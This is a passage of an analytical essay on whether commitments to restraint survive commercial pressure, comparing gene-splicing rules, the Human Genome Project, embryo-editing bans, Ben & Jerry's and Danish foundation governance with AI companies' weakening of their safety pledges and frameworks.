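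NIH's advisers also stopped short of abolishing the rules. In 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed making them voluntary and removing all penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory. By then the remaining rules hindered few researchers, so keeping them required little sacrifice. The committee lasted until 2019. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, laments that NIH replaced it, with little public notice.

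### How the human genome stayed public

The Human Genome Project resisted commercial pressure for longer and under a more direct challenge. It began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, provided most of its money. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put new stretches of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably within 24 hours, and would not patent them. These Bermuda principles limited profit and control but had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

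In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome by 2001, four years before the public project's deadline. A maker of sequencing machines funded the company. Celera expected to spend about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's budget. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent a few hundred genes.

The Bermuda principles now helped the project's rival, Celera, which could download the public laboratories' results every day and combine them with its own, which it kept private. The public project's leaders could have delayed their releases, but they kept publishing and tried to go faster. The Wellcome Trust sharply increased its funding within days, and the Americans brought forward their target for a first draft to the spring of 2000, accepting a rougher draft to meet it. Competition therefore sped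 up the project and lowered the quality of its early results, but did not make it less open.

The two sides also discussed combining their data, but the talks failed in early 2000, partly because Celera wanted to restrict other companies' use of the result for up to five years. In June they announced their drafts together at the White House. Celera let academics use its version under certain conditions and charged companies for it, but few customers will keep paying for something when they can get a close equivalent free. Celera turned to developing drugs, and in 2005 it stopped selling subscriptions and gave its data to a public database. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent a naturally occurring human gene.

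The public genome project shows that restraint can last under real pressure. Its laboratories kept their promise of openness even though this made them more likely to lose a famous race. They could do so because their funders wanted openness and had enough money to match the challenger. The work also had an end, and once the sequence was online, no later director could withdraw it, as with CERN's release of the web. At about $3 billion over 13 years, the project also cost far less than a frontier AI laboratory does.

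### Editing embryos

The genetic engineering of people, which Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar, is now more strictly limited than the experiments the scientists discussed there. A person whose genes were edited as an embryo can pass the changes on to their children. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that nobody should even consider such editing without clear medical benefit and "absolute assurance of complete safety". Editing embryos became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA.

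In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 Berg joined 17 others in calling for a moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Many governments had already restricted this. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited it, and since 2015 the United States Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

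These limits have held for eight years, as far as anyone has publicly reported, but until recently they faced little commercial pressure. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few patients need editing. The technique can also make unintended cuts or change only some of an embryo's cells. A company that sold it too early would face ruinous lawsuits, so commercial caution has so far supported the same limits as fear of harm.

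Investors began to challenge the limits on embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. In New York, Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics, which wants to correct genes that cause disease. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes Origin's aim as proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company has been testing its method on cells.

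Neither programme breaks the limits, which apply to pregnancies rather than research. The work could answer questions that a prohibition leaves open, much as the mouse experiment did for gene splicing. But investors who have paid for a safety study will want a favourable result, and if the studies go well, outsiders will again find it hard to separate changes in the evidence from changes in the interests. This time, at least in America, a company cannot decide for itself. But the ban is vulnerable because Congress has to renew it in every year's budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later.

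## Companies bound to a mission: Ben &amp; Jerry's and the Danish foundations

Governments set the most durable limits on radio and embryo editing. A company can also try to bind itself by giving lasting power to people its investors did not choose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Such arrangements have survived for more than a century in Denmark, mostly where they protect a profitable business. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, kept their power for 25 years, but lost it just over four years after they used it in a way that cost their owner a lot.

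### Two quiet decades

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as family farming. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the unusual terms of the sale. Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, but nine of the eleven board seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors and could be removed only by each other. These directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand, and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with it.

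For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the directors' account, they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If so, the directors prevailed even though it cost Unilever money. Even in this period, they considered suing Unilever at times.

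### The fight over sales in Israeli-controlled territory

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. It said it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, when the licence expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under another arrangement, but the directors publicly disowned that promise.

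Several American states then sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion, and Zinger sued. Estimates of what the decision cost Unilever vary. Fried and Reiter say nearly $10 billion of its market value disappeared very quickly, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure measures the effect of the decision alone, because Unilever published disappointing results that same week. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but the decision may not have been the reason, because he had also failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK.

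In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names (Fortune, 2022). Ben & Jerry's directors sued, arguing that the deal broke the 2000 merger agreement. The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grew them. In 2024 the directors sued again, saying that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked their statements about Gaza.

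Unilever stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, in 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. In December it spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, keeping 19.9% of the shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including years already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone by late January.

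On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his ruling that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". He conceded that this was in tension with the authority the merger agreement gave them. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments.

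Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also said it would replace the foundation. Cohen, who is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand, said the company had appointed the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required. In September Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

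Ben & Jerry's still takes political positions that many Americans oppose. In *Act Now to Protect Students* (2026) it asked customers to help keep immigration agents away from schools, and in *Take Action to Support Trans Rights* (2026) it pressed Congress to act. Such campaigns are part of the brand's appeal, so Magnum has a commercial reason to permit them. Ben & Jerry's has not shown that its new directors could insist on a position Magnum thought bad for business.

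### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that mission guardians may do too little because investors, founders and staff with shares wear them down, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can replace ordinary directors and reward them with shares, but they cannot replace these guardians, and no one can design a bonus for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended to measure. Guardians may therefore take large risks with other people's money and misjudge those risks.

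Harm to investors does not by itself mean that the arrangement failed, since guardians exist to put the mission above profit. Fried and Reiter count it as a failure when guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They call this "double trouble" and conclude that guardians can be "worse than useless". At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but their actions left Zinger with a permanent right to sell there. At OpenAI, the directors endangered the investors' money by dismissing Altman. He returned, most of the directors left, and researchers known for their concern about safety later departed.

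They expect few companies to adopt such guardians in future, at least without a way for investors to remove them. They thought Anthropic was safer for investors because, when they wrote, a large majority of shareholders could end its Trust. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would help the public much, since competitors without guardians would do whatever those companies refused to do. This is a good argument against relying on any single laboratory's directors, however wise they are.

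The Ben & Jerry's case supports them only in part. The directors did misjudge how much power they had. But Unilever made the permanent deal with Zinger over the objections of the people responsible for the brand, which also shows an owner overriding a restraint once it became expensive. The result was not quite the opposite of what the directors wanted either, because Zinger lost the English version of the name and Palestinian farmers were promised money.

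Fried and Reiter also call these directors "fully insulated" from their owner, yet Magnum removed three of them by changing the bylaws. They reply that the change may prove unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if nobody could remove the directors. This is true, but Castel's ruling has since made it harder for such directors to defend themselves. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. Much of it, however, rests on public court papers.

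Fried and Reiter's interpretation of OpenAI is weaker. They concede that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, but they doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they distrust, and a better explanation to the staff might have changed the outcome without a change in the law. Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the safety-minded people OpenAI lost, had both supported Altman's return. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the old board had done nothing.

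### Were there only three?

Fried and Reiter say that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia don't count, because they have no outside investors, and neither do Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because the bodies that control them need the companies to make money.

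Reuters, the news agency, is a difficult case for this claim. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special share to trustees charged with protecting its independence and freedom from bias. The trustees could use it to outvote everyone else and block any takeover, including one that would profit investors. But when Thomson, a Canadian company, bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees waived the rule that no shareholder could own more than 15%. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive. If the trustees made a mistake, it was in doing too little rather than in acting recklessly.

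Hershey's guardians also came into serious conflict with investors. A trust that funds a school for poor children controls the chocolate company, and in 2002 its trustees planned to sell their stake. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees abandoned the sale. A state official had kept in place a restraint that the trustees wanted to drop. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

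| Company | Outside investors | What the guardians protect | Counted by Fried and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever, then Magnum | A social mission and the brand | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Humanity's benefit from AGI | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Humanity's long-term benefit from AI | Yes |
| Reuters | Yes | Independent news | Not discussed |
| Hershey | Yes | Income for a school | No |
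| Novo Nordisk | Yes | A stable company and medical research | No |
| Bosch, Mozilla, Patagonia | No | Various public purposes | No |

The list of three depends on how sharp a conflict has to be and when people could have foreseen it. Ben & Jerry's fits the definition poorly, because its mission in 2000 was mostly about farming, the environment and charity. Fried and Reiter write that nobody then would have imagined the later dispute. If companies are listed because a severe conflict eventually broke out, we should expect a high failure rate among them. Even if each arrangement had only a 50% chance of failing, two failures in two cases would happen a quarter of the time.

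Other scholars are more optimistic about companies that investors do not control. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a sense of purpose explains why nonprofit businesses survive in industries from beer to AI. In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), they add that purpose can motivate employees in place of shares. Most OpenAI staff had both, so OpenAI is a poor test of whether purpose works alone. Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish companies that a nonprofit owns for income from those it owns to pursue a social mission. They want the law to protect the second group from outside investors, whereas Fried and Reiter mainly worry about protecting investors from guardians.

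### How a foundation owns a brewery

Denmark has some of the best evidence on companies with guardians, because foundations control around a quarter of its hundred largest companies. A founder irrevocably gives a controlling stake to a foundation, a legal body with no owners. The foundation's board usually chooses its own successors, a public authority supervises the foundation, and the company's dividends pay for research or other good causes. J. C. Jacobsen, for example, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery.

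Shares with extra votes let a foundation keep control of its company while the company raises money from the public. If a foundation owns 25 of every 100 shares, and each of its shares carries ten votes while the others carry one, it has 250 of 325 votes, or 77%. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, and about 28% of the capital.

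In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) asked how foundation-owned companies do well without owners who profit from them. A 2013 version of the study used data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leadership is from the company's, for example because different people sit on the two boards. Companies with greater distance tended to perform better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate foundation board judges the company more objectively, much as an owner would. Success might also lead to distance, since larger and more profitable companies can more easily support two boards.

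In an earlier study of Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992, Thomsen (1996) found that the foundation-owned ones performed about as well as the rest. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that they also borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote Danish figures showing that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with 10% of others.

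Selection probably explains part of that gap, because the companies that founders give to foundations have usually succeeded already. Suppose that 20% of ordinary companies survive their first 15 years and 10% survive 40. Half of those that reach 15 years would then reach 40 without a foundation. If founders usually waited about 15 years before giving a company to a foundation, foundation ownership would explain only the difference between 50% and 60%. Even so, nothing in the studies suggests that companies must answer to investors to compete.

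These foundations limit investors' control, and that limit has lasted through wars, share sales and changes of management. But it rarely requires the company to give up a profitable product. Carlsberg's foundation loosened its own rule when the brewery needed capital. Until 2007 the foundation had to own at least 51% of the shares. It then lowered the minimum to 25%, provided it kept 51% of the votes, and the brewery soon took part in a large takeover. The foundation gave up some of its financial stake and kept control, much as OpenAI's nonprofit kept control when it exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for shares.

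### Novo Nordisk's new board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes against Novo Nordisk's board. The company's value had fallen by more than half since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly took obesity drug sales from it. In October the board proposed gradual changes to its membership, but the foundation wanted much larger ones. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors left, and in November Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, replaced Lund. He said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

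The foundation therefore took an active role, and with 77% of the votes it did not need anyone else's support. But it acted as a demanding investor would, to make the company more competitive, so the episode does not show whether it would halt a profitable drug for the public's sake. The change also put the same person in charge of both boards, which reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had linked to better results.

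The OpenAI Foundation also controls its company through special shares, but their boards overlap so much that the two have little independence from each other. The Danish record suggests that the foundation's control could last for decades. But control does not guarantee restraint, because a foundation can keep all its votes and use them to help the company grow.

### When nonprofit insurers became companies

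Long before OpenAI restructured, American regulators had to decide what a nonprofit owes the public when its business becomes a for-profit company. Most Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers began as nonprofits, and in 1994 their national association allowed members to operate for profit. Blue Cross of California had already moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint. At first it argued that it owed charity nothing, because it still existed as a nonprofit and owned most of WellPoint. After pressure from regulators and consumer groups, it gave more than $3 billion to two new health foundations in 1996.

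Other states divided the money differently. When Empire, a New York insurer, sold shares to the public in 2002, the state took 95% of the charitable proceeds, mostly to raise health workers' pay, and left 5% for a foundation. So politicians can redirect a charity's wealth even when they prevent investors from taking it.

Recovering the money did not always preserve the insurers' earlier conduct. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For-Profit?*, studied conversions in 11 states and found that premiums rose where the converting insurer had a large share of the market. A regulator who wants to preserve a nonprofit's conduct may have to refuse the conversion. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner refused to let CareFirst become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.4 billion, and CareFirst has remained a nonprofit. He found that its directors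 had neglected its nonprofit mission and objected to the large bonuses planned for its executives.

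## What the cases share, where they differ and what else could explain them

Restraints have usually lasted when somebody outside the organisation could enforce them. This pattern is clearer than any link with the need for money, although neither is strong. The table compares fifteen restraints on the conditions that should matter if commercial pressure causes erosion:

| Restraint | Need for outside capital | Rivals | Staff with equity | Who could enforce it | What happened |
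|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Large | Strong | Yes | The nonprofit's board, which gave it up | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's control by its nonprofit | Large | Strong | Yes | Two attorneys general | Kept |
| DeepMind's ban on military use | None: Google paid | Strong | Yes, in Google | The sellers, who now worked for Google | Lost by 2026 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Large | Strong | Yes | Anthropic | Withdrawn in 2026 |
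| Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon use | Large | Strong | Yes | Anthropic | Kept |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Large | Strong | Yes | Anthropic and some shareholders | Kept |
| Little advertising on American radio | Large | Strong | Little or none | A federal commission, from 1927 | Lost by 1934 |
| The BBC's refusal of advertising | None: licence fee | Weak until 1955 | Little or none | Parliament and the Post Office | Kept |
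| NSFNET's ban on commercial traffic | None: public money | Growing | Little or none | The National Science Foundation | Dropped by 1995 |
| Wikipedia's refusal of advertising | Small | Weak | Little or none | Volunteers, who could leave with a copy | Kept |
| Gene-splicing safeguards | Small for universities | Strong | A few founders | NIH, for its grant holders | Relaxed from 1978 |
| The genome project's open data | None: public and charitable money | Strong | Little or none | The project's funders | Kept |
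| Limits on embryo editing | Small so far | Weak | Little or none | Governments | Kept so far |
| Powers of Ben & Jerry's directors | None: Unilever paid | Ordinary | Little or none | The directors, in court | Lost in 2025 |
| Danish foundations' control | Moderate | Varied | Little or none | A public authority | Kept |

Counting the rows gives these survival rates:

| Condition | Kept where the condition held | Kept elsewhere |
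|---|---|---|
| Large need for outside capital | 3 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Strong rivals | 4 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Most staff held equity | 3 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Somebody other than managers, directors or owners could enforce the restraint | 6 of 9 | 2 of 6 |

If outside enforcement made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Some labels are also debatable, such as "outsiders" for Wikipedia's volunteers. An enforcer has to want the restraint, but the American radio commission preferred commercial stations and the National Science Foundation wanted the internet to grow.

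The need for capital matters more than it seems from the counts alone. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trustees have publicly stopped anything their company badly wanted to do, so both may have survived because they did little to hold their company back. Of the other four restraints where the need for capital was large, only one lasted.

The organisations behind the six AI restraints all had strong rivals and staff with equity, so these conditions cannot explain why three of the restraints survived. The harm each restraint did to the business explains more. The profit cap put off investors, and Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused for long, whereas refusing the Pentagon cost it a small part of its revenue. DeepMind's military ban doesn't fit this explanation, because Google could easily have afforded to keep it. The genome project doesn't fit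 either, because it stayed open although this helped its competitor.

### Does a company's structure change what it does?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. If structure mattered much, three companies that differ so widely in it should behave differently when their missions conflict with profit. Lévesque concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", because they need so much money to train and run their systems. That need will not end soon, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

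Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve *any* tension in favour of financial interest is too strong, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, and Google, which is not, both accepted similar terms. The companies' conduct did not follow their structure, which supports Lévesque's narrower finding that structure alone does not make companies keep to their missions. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* suggests this is because giving formal control to guardians leaves investors, founders and suppliers with the informal power that comes from providing money, skill and computers.

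All three companies compete in the same expensive market, so comparing them cannot show whether these structures would work under less pressure, or whether the companies would have behaved worse without them.

In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit but also give campaigners new tools, including shareholder activism and securities law. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices risks a lawsuit. That risk may make companies more careful about what they promise without making them any safer. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

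### Grades, scores and counted changes

Broader surveys reduce the risk of drawing conclusions from a few dramatic stories. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments the companies had made to the American government, mostly in 2023. The researchers split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024.

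Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured change directly by comparing successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Four companies appear in all three studies:

| Company | White House commitments with public evidence | Safety Index score (4.3 is the maximum) | Share of changes to existing safety commitments that loosened them |
|---|---|---|---|
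| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 (C+) | 88% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 (C) | 94% |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 (C) | 58% |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 (D+) | 46% |

The three organisations whose founders feared AI came first, second and third in the Safety Index. They averaged 2.32, against 0.75 for the other six companies, so whatever they have given up, they still do more on safety than most. Their scores may also be higher because the index rewards disclosure, and established American companies with large policy teams publish more. Musk also warned about AI before founding xAI, yet xAI got an F.

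The index measures how safe a company's practices look at one time, so it cannot by itself show erosion. Between the winter and summer editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. But the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers preparation for the worst dangers.

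The grades depend on the judgement of people who already worry about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Four companies did not answer its survey, and three of those got an F. One of them, the French company Mistral, objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models and let customers add their own safeguards.

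Wang and colleagues found much more variation between companies than one would expect from uniform commercial pressure. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

That seems to fit the commercial explanation, but the weakest results were for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Companies have every commercial reason to guard these. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence at all from 11 of the 16, probably in part because companies keep their security secret. A low score can therefore mean silence rather than a broken promise. (The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure fits its other numbers better.)

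Zhu's results are the best evidence of a general loosening. Of 306 changes to existing commitments at seven companies, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. But the new versions also added 173 commitments. If additions count as tightening, only 48% of all changes loosened the frameworks. These figures give every change equal weight, so withdrawing a promise to pause counts no more than dropping one item from a list of tests. Also, only Zhu and a set of language models coded the changes, and Anthropic, one of the companies studied, made those models.

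### Did the founders want power or wealth all along?

Some critics think there was never much sincere restraint to erode. De Brún and Satija, in *Big Tech's Big Lie*, call public benefit status "a mirage of altruism" that helps companies avoid regulation and grab power. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls it ethics-washing and includes xAI among its examples. Public benefit status is poor evidence of good intentions, since anyone can adopt it.

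If the founders mainly wanted power, they should have kept control even when investors would have paid for it, whereas commercial pressure should have led them to trade control for the capital they needed. The evidence here fits the critics' view better. OpenAI's founders fought over who would be in charge before they had any investors, and Anthropic's founders acquired a majority of the general votes just as they sold shares to the public. But founders who sincerely wanted to protect a mission from investors would have done the same.

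A desire for wealth explains the cases less well. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, although they have not yet fulfilled the pledge. People who cared only about money would also have had little reason to defy the Pentagon.

### Did they change their minds about the danger?

Altman and Amodei became more alarmed about AI, but we would expect them to sound calmer if their companies had loosened their rules because they had learned that AI was safer than they thought. In September 2026 both addressed the United Nations Security Council and, according to Bengio (2026) in *Bengio*, gave speeches very similar to his own warning that AI had to slow down. Gene splicing is a much better example of rules being loosened because of reassuring evidence.

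The leaders may instead have changed their minds about whether one company's restraint does any good. Anthropic gave this reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, and leaders could believe it while growing more afraid of AI. If this explanation is right, a company should accept burdensome rules that also bind its competitors, whereas a company that only wants revenue would ask for such rules in public and oppose their specific provisions. The Safety Index reviewers did not list Anthropic among the companies that fitted the second description, but they did list Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose reassuring messages did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

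People who have honestly changed their minds also have no reason to report a loosened rule less clearly than a tightened one. Zhu found that companies, in their own accounts of their revisions, did not clearly identify 70% of the loosened commitments, compared with 52% of the tightened ones. Zhu does not infer that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write such accounts may just be more interested in what is new.

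### Was it the government, or China?

If government pressure eroded restraint, military limits should have weakened first, even at companies that did not need money, and the changes should have followed political events more closely than funding rounds. Google's conduct fits this well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a presidential order revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements in January 2025. Google dropped its weapons pledge the next month. But government pressure cannot explain the removal of OpenAI's profit cap, since no official is known to have asked for it.

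Governments can also push companies towards restraint. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Officials feared that the model's hacking capabilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The slow release of Mythos is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's own restraint than it seemed.

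Rivalry with China gives companies a reason to hurry that would remain even if AI made no profit. Bengio describes the argument that the United States must be first to build AI that improves itself, and rejects it because neither country is ready to build such AI safely. The argument is also suspiciously useful to the companies, because it presents the pursuit of commercial advantage as a national duty. But it would give a state laboratory just as strong a reason to hurry.

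### Has restraint moved into law?

A company might drop a promise because a legal duty has replaced it, in which case the public would lose nothing. OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of such a replacement, which the commercial explanation does not predict. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained, some stricter than the company's earlier rules. These concessions may not be permanent, though. Fortune (2026) quotes one prediction that OpenAI will ask to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

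Elsewhere the law has mostly added reporting requirements. California requires large developers to justify any material change to their published frameworks within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to review their frameworks every year and send each update to its AI Office within five working days. A developer can meet both requirements and still weaken its framework if it gives a reason.

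Zhu's data suggest that replacement explains few of the changes. Where companies had published an account of their revisions, only eight of the 187 loosened commitments had moved to another document or a non-binding section. The rest had become weaker or disappeared, though some may survive as legal duties that the study did not trace.

### Two ways to misread the record

Choosing famous failures exaggerates how often restraint fails. Suppose 40 of 100 restraints fail, and journalists write about 90% of the failures but only 20% of the survivals. Readers will hear of 36 failures and 12 survivals and think that three quarters of restraints fail. The fifteen cases in the table have a different bias, because the BBC and Wikipedia were chosen as well-known survivors.

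A better method is to start with everyone who made a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. That means 40% failed to keep a promise that was easy to keep. However, most of these eight were not at the frontier, and they failed to adopt a framework in the first place rather than abandoning one later.

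The opposite mistake is to treat every change as a surrender to commercial pressure. A company may be correcting a badly designed rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company may also simplify a public document while tightening its internal practice.

The wording sometimes helps outsiders to tell what has happened. Google DeepMind once set a danger threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It later replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". Its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions and did not mention removing the number. There may have been a good scientific reason for the change, but a threshold without a number is easier to interpret in the company's favour.

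### Leave, stay or regulate

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, called for researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and he did not expect adequate regulation in time. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

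Bengio offered LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, as an alternative. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he said he had a plan to raise billions more. LawZero has no shareholders, but OpenAI had none in 2017 either. The new commitment is about a sixth of 1% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026, so LawZero will avoid OpenAI's problem only if its methods are much cheaper or it can do useful work with less advanced models.

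The best reason for cautious researchers to stay is that their departure leaves a less cautious staff. If 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would insist on caution and 20 of those 40 leave, the cautious share falls from 40% to 25%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed Coxon's warning but kept their jobs. They may be using their influence well, but Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe.

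Staff have the most influence when they threaten to leave together unless the company meets a specific demand, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Bengio's appeal names no demand that, if met, would lead people to stay, so it gives up that leverage. The appeal makes more sense for researchers who have already tried and failed to change their company. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. If he is right, an evaluator who can examine several companies may do more good than another safety researcher inside one.

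The record of outside enforcement supports regulation more than it supports leaving or staying. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an October letter that also asked for AI security breaches to be made public. Bengio signed it within days of doubting that regulation would come in time. The two are consistent, because people can work for something they expect to arrive late.

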